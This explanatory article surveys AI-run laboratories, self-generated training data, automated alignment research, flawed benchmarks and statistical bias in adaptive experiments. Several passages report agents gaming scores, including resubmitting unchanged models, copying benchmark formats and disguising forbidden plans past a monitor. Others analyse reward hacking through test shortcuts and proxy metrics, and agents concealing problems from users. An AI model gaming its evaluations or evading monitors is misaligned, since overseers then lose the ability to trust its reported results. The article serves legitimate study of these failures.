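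Smith and colleagues took the Stanford mixture's yield from the published paper rather than making the mixture again in their own laboratory. They used the same prices per unit, so the comparison is fair on price, but the lysate, equipment and people were different. The comparison also doesn't show whether a language model was the best way to search, because nobody gave a Gaussian process or a team of biochemists the same number of plates. Some of the studies of catalysts and benchmark problems did include that kind of comparison.

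The headline figures also come from final measurements that staff made by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, where mixtures usually get more oxygen than in the wells of a plate. The mixture with the lowest cost yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but 0.29 in the 384-well plates, the lowest plate yield of the six finalists. The Stanford mixture yielded about 0.25 in such plates, as estimated from a graph. Another finalist yielded 0.72 in plates and cost $430 a gram in tubes, so it may be more useful for robotic laboratories, although its plate yield varied by more than half of its average.

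The loop was therefore optimising a proxy for the reported result, so staff sensibly picked a varied set of good mixtures and retested them in larger containers. If they had kept only the mixtures with the highest yields in plates, they might have discarded the cheapest one.

These results all concern one protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced six in amounts visible with a standard laboratory stain, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it still has to show that the results extend to other proteins and other cell-free systems.

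GPT-5's explanations need more testing than its mixtures do. For example, the model attributed higher yields to spermidine, a cheap ingredient. In the last round, the median yield was 0.253 grams per litre with spermidine and 0.131 without it, but GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine, and those mixtures may have been better in other ways. Smith and colleagues call its explanations plausible but say they require further experiments.

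Jewett, whose recipe lost the comparison, said "it's a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

### Agents that write the procedure too

Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures so that GPT-5 could work on chemistry instead of debugging equipment. In AutoDNA, a system built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and published in *Nature* in November 2026, software writes the procedures as well. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version.

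A user types one instruction, such as to test a sample for a particular genetic sequence. One agent drafts a procedure with help from a second, which searches the scientific literature. A third rules out procedures that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have, and a fourth writes the code for the instruments. A fifth runs the code when the instruments are free, checks the results and sends them back. If the results fall short of the target, a sixth agent suggests reasons, and the first drafts a new procedure.

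The agents need to know what each instrument can do in order to write working code. AutoDNA breaks each instrument's functions into small commands described in plain language. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. The agent wrote an outline that no instrument could execute when it lacked these descriptions, but with them it wrote working code for a genetic test. It added a step to close the tubes' lids so that the liquid wouldn't evaporate. It also found that its code had left out the step that transfers the reagents, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells.

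In another experiment, the agents looked for a better way to build DNA one letter at a time with an enzyme. They compared two washing solutions, kept the better one, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients. The yield rose to over 98% per step. When they tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell, and they stopped.

These agents had more options than GPT-5 because they found possible changes in the literature, while GPT-5 filled 11 µL from a prepared list. A later measurement on an eight-letter sequence averaged 97.7% per step, which Wu and colleagues describe as comparable to the best result people had reached by hand. At that rate, about 83% of the strands would be complete after eight letters, but only about 10% after a hundred.

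The version described in Nature can run more than 20 types of instrument. Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* ("How far can AI work in the laboratory?"), reports that it carried out 11,382 equipment operations to store data in DNA and read them back without an error. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), a news summary of the paper, reports that it also identified a cancer mutation that doctors had already detected. The researchers knew the right answer in both tests, from the original file and the clinical finding, so the tests are a good check on whether a long chain of operations worked. An experiment with an unknown answer would also test whether the agents can tell a discovery from a fault.

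AutoDNA's hypotheses are mostly about why a procedure underperforms. A system for studying yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden (2026) instead used logical rules to generate 1,933 candidate hypotheses, of which only a selected few were tested. With so many candidates, the choice of which to test largely determines what anyone learns, so readers need to know how the hypotheses were selected as well as the results.

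### A common way to operate instruments

AutoDNA's creators had to build their own connections between agents and instruments. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a trial of a shared specification for such connections, the Model Hardware Standard. Each device gets a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "read the temperature" and "set the temperature" into the device's own language. Users describe the device in plain language, including facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The driver uses these descriptions to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

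Such a limit doesn't depend on the agent remembering an instruction. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested this by creating six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the partners' accounts by the IT company noze, reports that the system blocked all six before any device moved. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. Even if the six had been a random sample of all possible faults, catching every one would be compatible with missing almost 40% in the long run.

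The Carnegie Mellon team also had an agent measure how a response changes with dose, using a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Its first run tested concentrations of up to 200 micrograms per millilitre. At the top of that range the response had saturated, so adding more of the substance no longer changed the reading. The fitted curve accounted for less than 90% of the variation in the data (R² below 0.9). The agent discarded the plate, ran a fresh one with a maximum of 100 micrograms per millilitre, and accepted the second result without asking anyone.

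A competent technician would probably have done the same. But the agent decided which of two results counted, and an agent that repeats an experiment until the curve fits will sometimes get a good fit by luck. A reviewer can allow for this only if the record includes the result from the discarded plate.

Researchers at QuEra Computing, which builds quantum computers, separated the agent's experiments from the final test. A laser in these machines sometimes drifts from its exact frequency, and the company's own script corrected the drift 58% of the time. The agent, Claude, tried hundreds of changes to the script overnight on the real laser. The researchers then ran the finished script on a randomised set of disturbances without any agent, so the agent couldn't influence the test. The script succeeded 695 times out of 700. Engineers can also read it before they use it.

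### Commanded and realised conditions

R² measures how closely the points follow a curve, so it can be high even when the doses are wrong. If Carnegie Mellon's liquid handler had delivered half of every dose, the points would have fit the curve just as well, but every concentration on the graph would have been twice the true one.

Xu and colleagues distinguish between the condition that software commands, the condition that the apparatus produces, and what the instruments measure. For example, the software might command 2 µL of a reagent and 20 hours at 30 °C, but the sample may get 1.5 µL and 26 hours. The instrument then measures a brightness that depends on the actual condition.

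A hypothetical fault in the protein project shows how this can mislead a loop. In the project's last round, mixtures with 5 to 10 millimolar (mM) potassium phosphate gave strong yields, and mixtures with more than 25 mM gave almost none. Suppose most of the phosphate had settled at the bottom of its bottle, so that each droplet contained a quarter of the intended amount. The software orders 30 mM, the well receives 7.5 mM, and the yield is high.

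A loop that records only the command will identify 30 mM as a good concentration, even though no well contained 30 mM. Repeating the experiment with the same bottle gives the same high yield, but another laboratory that follows the recipe with a fresh bottle gets almost no protein.

When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20, and when a particular incubator was unavailable, others got 6 hours with shaking. Smith and colleagues didn't give GPT-5 the actual times until the fourth round, so before then it had no direct way to distinguish a better mixture from one that had been given longer to work. Controls on each plate could reveal that a whole plate was unusual, but GPT-5 didn't receive their individual readings until the fourth round either.

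Equipment can also report a problem without identifying its cause. At the biotechnology company Genentech, an agent using Claude was tuning how fast a machine draws up liquids. It judged each speed by how closely the result matched an expert's transfer on the same plate. Protein solutions tend to foam, and noze explains that bubbles change the volume drawn up, disturb the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and distort the final reading. When errors occurred, the agent retried in the same well with different settings, which produced more bubbles. Anthropic says the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the failure was physical, not a software bug. After that, it moved to clean wells and mixed less.

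Agents that change their own procedures add another source of variation between samples. When AutoDNA needed a heater that another experiment was using, its agents rewrote the code to hold the sample at a constant temperature in a thermal cycler instead. This saved time and was probably harmless. But if the two machines heat slightly differently, an analyst comparing the results needs to know which one heated each sample, and that isn't in the user's original instruction.

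Some experimental conditions are missing from the agent's commands. GPT-5 specified ingredients, but the amount of oxygen depended largely on the container and the mixing. This is probably why the same recipe produced ten times as much protein in a tube as in a plate. Even a perfect record of the volumes dispensed would not have explained the difference.

The remedy is to measure what reached the sample and store the result with the command. Xu and colleagues point out that a balance can establish how much material a robot delivered, whereas a camera pointed at the robot may only show that it was near the vessel. Ginkgo measured each plate's brightness before incubation, which confirmed that the machines had added the lysate and the known amounts of protein, but couldn't establish whether the phosphate was right. No laboratory can measure everything, because checks take time and some use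 up or alter the sample.

Xu and colleagues also recommend giving each trial a status, such as "valid negative" or "execution failure". The empty wells in AutoDNA's first draft show why. If the agent hadn't found the missing step, the instruments would probably have measured very little light, which is also what a healthy sample produces in a genetic test. If the result had been recorded only as "tested, no signal", the programming error would have looked like a medical result. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) identifies contamination, gradual drift and sample mix-ups as other ways biological experiments can differ from their digital descriptions.

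### How much of this is autonomous

The abstract of the GPT-5 paper says that human intervention was "largely limited to" preparing, loading and unloading materials. This is a reasonable description of a single round, in which no person chose a mixture or moved a plate between machines, but a poor one of the whole six months. The paper's list of contributions names eight people who loaded and unloaded the equipment, eight others who prepared lysate and six more who monitored the laboratory remotely, as well as those who wrote the procedures and the checking rules. OpenAI's announcement says more directly that improving the protocols and handling the reagents required human oversight.

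Xu and colleagues object to ranking laboratories on a single scale of autonomy. A laboratory where software picks the experiments and a person mixes the samples is not simply more or less autonomous than one where a person picks and a robot mixes. Laboratories that automate the same steps can also differ in whether they record what happened to the samples. Comparing laboratories by the five delegated decisions is more useful, though several entries are simplifications.

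| System | Question | What to change | Who or what receives it | What to measure | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam (2009) | people set the problem, software the hypotheses | software | software | people | software |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | people | model, within people's list | people's plate layout | people | model, but people chose what to retest |
| AutoDNA | user | agents | user's samples | agents | agents |
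| Carnegie Mellon trial | people | agent adjusted the doses | people | people | agent |

By this measure, the newer systems haven't simply taken over more decisions than Adam did. Adam's software formed its own hypotheses about genes, while GPT-5 worked towards a cost target that people had set. Language models have mainly added flexibility. AutoDNA's agents can work out a procedure for a new request, and GPT-5 could ask for a reagent that wasn't on its list, neither of which Adam was built to do.

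Calling a laboratory autonomous can also make its results sound better established than they are. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, announced in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials autonomously, and that the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned it. Whether a laboratory runs without people has no bearing on whether its software has identified a material correctly.

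*Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* counts a biological laboratory as automated only if its operators mainly support protocols that machines generate, instead of making their own experimental decisions. Even in such a laboratory, it holds the operators and their organisations accountable for safety, whether a person or an AI system designed the experiment.

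## AI systems that gather their own training data

GPT-5's experiments improved a recipe for making protein. Other AI systems train on the results of their own experiments, so the experiments change the systems that chose them.

A language model starts with a fixed dataset, mostly text that people wrote. It predicts the next word of a passage, and a training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model to make that word more likely. The model's predictions don't affect which passage comes next. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, a person or program gives the action a score (the reward), and the training program makes high-scoring actions more likely. The model's actions produce the data, so training that changes the model's behaviour also changes what it learns from next.

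### A maze with two corridors

Suppose an agent starts each run at a fork in a maze. The left corridor holds 1 coin and the right corridor holds 10. The agent keeps an estimate of what each corridor is worth, starting at zero for both. It takes the corridor with the higher estimate, or the left one if they are equal, and then moves that corridor's estimate halfway towards what it found:

```
new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (coins found − old estimate)
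```

| Run | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Choice | Coins found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | left | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | left | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0 | left | 1 |

After 1,000 runs, the agent has a good estimate for the left corridor. Its estimate for the right corridor hasn't changed, and another million runs wouldn't change it, because the agent never goes there. A model trained on recordings of 1,000 people, half of whom went right, would have learned about the 10 coins there even if all its early predictions had favoured the left.

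The usual remedy is exploration. If the agent picks a corridor at random in one run out of ten, the chance that it still hasn't tried the right-hand corridor after 50 runs is only about 8%. Its first visit raises the estimate for that corridor to 5, and it prefers to go right from then on. But suppose the 10 coins lie behind ten more forks, with one correct turn at each. Random turns would find them about once in 1,000 visits, and almost all the visits would seem to confirm that the corridor is worthless. A recording of one person finding the coins would be very useful here.

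### Learning from consequences instead of from people

Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that self-generated data will eventually far exceed human data in both scale and quality. They think that developers will soon have used up most of the human writing that could still improve a strong model, and that this writing contains no new theorems. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind mathematics program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more with the help of proof-checking software.

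They also object to human judgement as a source of rewards. Developers often train a model on experts' opinions of its answers. An expert may reject an odd-looking cake recipe after only reading it, and the model then learns to avoid a recipe that people would have enjoyed. Silver and Sutton would rather use ratings from people who have eaten the cake. They call such scores "grounded rewards", and their other examples include exam results, a material's tensile strength and a user's resting heart rate. They point out that an agent trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and would have needed experiments to get beyond that.

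To turn measurements into an objective, someone still has to decide which ones count, how much each counts and over what period. Suppose a user asks a health agent to make her fitter, and the developer rewards the agent for lowering her resting heart rate. Beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, would achieve this without making her fitter. If the developer adds hours of sleep to the reward, sleeping pills would also raise the score. Although the heart rate is measured from the world, a person decided that a lower one means a fitter user. With grounded rewards, people therefore exercise their judgement in writing the scoring formula rather than in rating individual answers, and one mistake in the formula affects everything the agent learns.

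Silver and Sutton's partial answer is a neural network that combines many measurements into a reward and keeps adjusting the combination according to the user's feedback, much as people change a goal when they notice someone gaming it. This would help if the user noticed the problem. But a user who feels well and sees her heart rate falling may say she is satisfied despite a problem, and an agent could also raise her reported satisfaction by influencing her. Feedback also can't undo an irreversible action, and a capable agent might learn to hide whatever would have prompted the correction. If every available combination of measurements rewards something harmful, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help. Silver and Sutton accept that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed and that agents acting over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They also expect the slowness of physical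 experiments to act as a brake.

The disagreement depends largely on how often people can write a score that stays close to what they want while a system optimizes hard for it. Programming should be one of the easiest cases, because a computer can run code in moments and record exactly what it does.

### Practice problems that a model writes for itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) trained language models on programming puzzles that the models wrote themselves. For each puzzle, the model writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out a missing part. In one type of puzzle it predicts the output, and in another it finds an input that would produce a given output. In the third it sees some inputs and outputs and writes a program that also works on others it hasn't seen. The only example the model received at the start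 was a program that returns its input unchanged.

Before accepting a puzzle, the system checks that the program runs without an error, uses no banned software packages and gives the same output twice. The model gets a reward for solving puzzles and a separate one for writing them:

```
reward for writing a puzzle = 0                  if the model always or never solves it
                            = 1 − success rate   otherwise
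```

A puzzle that the model solves in six of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.25. Puzzles that it always solves get no reward, because it has nothing left to learn from them, and neither do puzzles that it never solves. The reward is highest for puzzles that the model rarely solves, at 0.875 for one success in eight compared with 0.5 for four in eight, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty.

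Luck can also produce one success in eight. Suppose a program runs a number through a long series of calculations and returns the remainder after dividing by 8. A model that can't follow the calculations can still guess the answer about one time in eight, so the puzzle earns about as much reward as one the model is about to master. This resembles the coin flip that an information-seeking rule has to learn to ignore, but this formula doesn't subtract the noise.

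The training still worked well. The table shows average scores on human-written programming and mathematics tests for models of different sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Starting model | Size | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 3 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 7 | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | 14 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
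| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points. That model scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. This is good evidence for Silver and Sutton's view, but the lead is small, given that some of the mathematics tests have only 30 questions. With Llama, an existing method that used human-selected problems did better, gaining 4.5 points. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since all the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code.

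Running the code shows only what the program outputs. If the model writes a program called "average" that divides by the wrong number, the computer records the wrong average as the correct output. Predicting that output may still be useful practice, but it doesn't teach the model whether the program does what its name describes. In the third type of puzzle, the model also writes a short description of the hidden program as a hint, and nothing checks that the description is accurate. The system's designers deliberately made it reject programs that give different outputs on different runs, so the model never practises on simulations that use chance.

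The checker also scores only the answer and its format, so a correct answer earns the full reward even if the reasoning before it is worrying. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama model occasionally produced such reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment".

### Agents that do machine-learning research

Research often has no correct answer against which a program can check the output. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such work. It uses the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which were unpublished so that the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives unfamiliar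 kinds of data.

An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 for model calls, a computing budget and full web access. It then submitted a paper, and researchers who wrote the original study graded it as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the graders gave one of the two papers a 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

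Both agents started with reasonable ideas and gave up on the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six hand-designed signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal from inside the model would help. Like the agent in the maze, they stopped collecting the data that might have changed their conclusions. Both could have afforded more experiments, since they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

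Each agent could also have another copy of the model review its paper. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same problems as the human graders, including the leap from six failed signals to a general conclusion. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one, so it's unclear whether an AI reviewer could provide the missing score.

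Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents fell well short even though the researchers stepped in three times, to fix a software fault, to give them an extra day and to ask for clearer writing. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

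Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in a project where it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including stating falsehoods under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read each other's results, and each repeatedly proposed a training method and wrote the code for it. A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, rejected code that used benchmark questions or copied answers from a stronger model. Each approved method ran for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program then tested the resulting model.

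The tests measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method had closed:

```
share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)
```

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to increase the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only some benchmark scores. The researchers also disqualified methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

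For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Using varied benchmarks seems to have mattered a good deal, because methods optimised on only one did not generalise.

These methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. For example, in tests of which parts of the system mattered, two runs of the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap on the problem of agreeing with users.

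Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. It's hard to conclude much from this comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it probably benefited from luck. In another set of runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

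In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The model trained on them scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise scores on the same kind of audit, which covered only the ten failures.

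Some agents also gamed their scores. A review of all 1,601 methods flagged 39 as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The agent that mixed food colouring similarly kept submitting nearly identical mixtures. Other flagged agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 methods was reported as the best, although one lucky resubmission reached the top three for its failure. The count includes only what the reviewing model, also Claude Opus 4.8, recognised as cheating, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

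The main runs of both projects used the same model, but the score and the difference in standards may both have contributed to the different outcomes. A score allows an agent to try 150 methods and discard the failures, which the agents writing papers couldn't do. Improving on an untrained model is also easier than satisfying specialists who have spent months on a question.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when results are hard to check, automated safety research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice, leading developers to trust a model they shouldn't. Chen and colleagues consider their own task comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works, but how safe it is depends on how accurate those benchmarks are.

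### When the automatic test is wrong

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, contains 500 real software problems. The agent changes a program's code, and automatic tests check whether the change solves the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

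Problems that models often fail are more likely than others to have faulty tests, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original programmer's solution could pass a test that rejects every other correct solution, and its higher score would reflect memorization more than skill.

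A faulty test does more damage when developers use it for training, because it then changes what the model does. Suppose the online shop wants a function that rejects any order without a delivery address. The instructions don't specify the error message, but the test accepts only "Address missing". A function that correctly rejects the order and reports "No address" gets a reward of zero. Training then makes the model less likely to write that function and teaches it to guess the test's wording.

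The test might also include only one order without an address, order 1042. A program that refuses order 1042 and accepts every other order would pass. If 30% of the model's attempts use this shortcut and 5% solve the problem properly, training will reinforce the shortcut six times as often.

Some errors are less harmful. If a test rejects correct answers with probability a and passes wrong ones with probability b, then

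```
average advantage of a correct answer = (1 − a) − b
```

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a correct answer earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average. Training is slower than with a perfect test but still favors correct answers. This assumes the errors are random. In the shop's case, the "No address" function fails every time and the shortcut passes every time, so the advantage is −1. Running the test again gives the same wrong result, and more training makes the shortcut more common.

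A system that chooses its own problems might start to favor problems with faulty tests. Suppose a model can always solve a certain kind of problem, but the test rejects nine out of ten of its answers over their wording. The measured success rate is 10%, so the Absolute Zero formula would give a reward of 0.9 for writing such a problem, and the model would learn to write more of them. If the test rejected every answer, the reward would be zero, and the model would tend to abandon that kind of problem. Absolute Zero largely avoids this because it gets its answers by running the code, but a system that wrote its own tests could easily run into it.

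A second test not used in training, like the hidden benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, would catch the shortcut if it used a different order number. It wouldn't help with the error message if the same programmer wrote both tests and expected "Address missing" in each.

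## Statistical bias in data the algorithm chose to collect

When earlier results influence which observations a system makes later, the average of the results can be wrong even if every result is correct. Data gathered this way is called adaptively collected, and every bandit algorithm collects such data by design.

### Three trials of two equal options

Suppose the online shop has two pages, A and B, and exactly half of the visitors to each press the button. The software doesn't have this information. It shows page A to the first visitor and page B to the second. It shows the third visitor whichever page did better, or chooses by coin toss if they tied.

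| First result for A | First result for B | Chance that A gets the third visitor | A's expected final average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| success | success | 50% | 0.875 |
| success | failure | 100% | 0.75 |
| failure | success | 0% | 0 |
| failure | failure | 50% | 0.125 |

In the first row, page A starts with an average of 1. If it gets the third visitor, its average stays at 1 or falls to 0.5 with equal probability, which makes 0.75 on average. If it doesn't, its average stays at 1. The midpoint is 0.875. The four rows are equally likely, so

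```
expected average = (0.875 + 0.75 + 0 + 0.125) / 4 = 0.4375
```

The true rate is 0.5, and page B's expected average falls short of it by the same amount. The second and third rows show why. When A has the lucky start, it gets a further trial, which brings its expected average down towards 0.5. When A has the unlucky start, it gets no further trial, so its average stays at zero. If a coin toss had always decided which page got the third visitor, the expected average would be exactly 0.5.

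The bias can also distort a comparison between pages. Under this rule, the observed average for a page with a true rate of m is expected to be m(1 − m)/4 too low. If page A's true rate is 50% and page B's is 90%, their expected averages are 43.75% and 87.75%, so the expected gap is 44 points instead of 40.

A manager who looks only at the winning page will, on average, overestimate how good it is, even though the same data underestimate each page on average. With three visitors and two equally good pages, the higher of the two final averages has an expected value of 0.6875.

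Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this underestimation is general for algorithms that meet two conditions. First, if the algorithm would choose an option with a certain average, it would also choose that option with a higher average, all else (including the number of trials) being equal. Second, when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. The expected average of every option is then at or below its true value, and the two are equal only if the option's own results have no influence on how often the algorithm tries it. With just two options, the first condition is enough.

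Common bandit rules, including Thompson sampling and a leading version of the upper confidence bound, meet both conditions. When Nie and colleagues simulated this version of the upper confidence bound with three options, the bias in the estimate for the best option soon shrank to almost nothing because the algorithm kept choosing it. The other options could remain underestimated. A shop can therefore expect a fairly accurate figure for the page it keeps and less accurate figures for the pages it drops.

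### Dividing by the propensity

The standard repair is to leave some chance in every choice, record the propensity, and divide each result by it. Suppose the software now gives the third visitor to the page that is ahead with a probability of 90%, and to the other page with a probability of 10%. Page A's score for that visitor is

```
score = result / propensity   if the visitor saw page A
      = 0                     if the visitor saw page B
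```

If A is behind, it gets the third visitor one time in ten and succeeds in half of those cases. Each success counts as 1/0.1, or 10, so A scores 10 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to the true rate of 0.5. The same holds for any propensity above zero, because the less likely a page is to be shown, the more each of its successes counts. Averaging this score with A's first result, which had a propensity of 1, gives an expected estimate of 0.5. Randomness alone does not remove the bias, since the expected plain average under the 90% rule is still only 0.45.

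The original rule always showed the page that was ahead, so A's propensity was zero whenever it was behind. In that case there is no result to divide by the propensity, and the score is always 0. Averaged over all four rows of the table, the third visitor's score is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Averaging that with the first result gives (0.5 + 0.375)/2, or 0.4375, the same figure that needed correcting.

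Small propensities cause a different problem, which the spread of the scores makes visible.

| Propensity | Score for a success | How often it occurs | Average score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 45% | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 2.18 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 7.05 |
| 0 | none | never | 0 | 0 |

If A fails with the first visitor and then succeeds with the second at a propensity of 0.1, its estimated success rate is (0 + 10)/2, or 500%. Errors like this average out over many visitors, but the number of visitors needed rises roughly in inverse proportion to the propensity. The last row is the most dangerous, because a program that calculated uncertainty only from the spread of the scores would report a rate of zero with a margin of error of zero.

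Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show that large samples don't remove the difficulty. They simulated a million trials of two identical options, splitting them evenly for the first half and then giving 90% to the option that was ahead. Dividing each outcome by the probability of assigning that option removed the bias. But the estimates for an option clustered tightly if it had been ahead at halfway and spread out if it had been behind, so the combined estimates didn't follow a bell curve. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a bell curve, so a "95%" interval may not contain the truth 95% of the time.

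Their remedy has two parts. The first uses a prediction, made from earlier data only, and lets each trial correct it:

```
score = prediction + (result − prediction) / propensity   if chosen
      = prediction                                        if not chosen
```

A poor prediction doesn't introduce bias, and a good one reduces the noise. If the software predicts 0.5 for page A, the standard deviation at a propensity of 0.1 falls from 2.18 to 1.58.

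The second part weights each score according to the propensity at the time. A score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/propensity, so one suitable weight is the square root of the propensity (0.71 at a propensity of 0.5 and 0.32 at 0.1), which makes every trial contribute about equally to the variance. The total spread then no longer depends on which option was ahead at halfway, and the usual confidence intervals work in large samples. The weighting does introduce a small bias in small samples.

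These adaptive weights can't fix the estimate for an option that the algorithm tried a few times and then abandoned. Hadad and colleagues also assume that the propensities are known and that the options' true rates don't change during the experiment. An analyst could skip the corrections if the propensities settled early and stayed stable for most of the data. But people often use adaptive experiments because they can run only a few trials, so there may be little data after the propensities settle.

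### Checking results as they arrive

Checking an experiment repeatedly and stopping as soon as the result looks significant is a related mistake, and a closed loop may check after every result. A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once. Using it after each of five equal batches of data raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%, and the chance approaches 100% if the checking continues indefinitely.

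Some tests stay valid no matter how often the analyst checks the results. Suppose she wants evidence that the true rate at which visitors press a page's button is above 50%, and she bets on each visitor. She starts with $1, which grows by 20% each time a visitor presses the button and shrinks by 20% each time one doesn't. If the true rate is 50%, every bet is fair, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every visitor, stop whenever she likes, and treat reaching $20 as significant at the 5% level. The test stays valid if an algorithm decides who sees the page, as long as it decides before the visitor responds, because each bet is still fair given everything that came before. Hadad and colleagues point to methods based on the mathematics of fair games as an alternative to confidence intervals based on the bell curve.

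This freedom means the analyst needs stronger evidence. After 100 visitors, she needs 63 presses to have $20, whereas 59 would be enough in a one-sided test planned for exactly 100 visitors. The method also doesn't correct the bias in the page's plain average. She stops when the page has had a good run, so the average at that moment tends to be too high.

### Advertisements that reach different people

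Propensity weighting requires a log of the propensities, and advertisers who run tests on platforms such as Facebook don't get one. Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* that the platform randomly makes each user eligible for advertisement A or B. Its algorithm then decides which eligible users see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond to it. The two audiences therefore differ, which is called divergent delivery, and the comparison mixes the effect of the advertisement with the effect of the audience.

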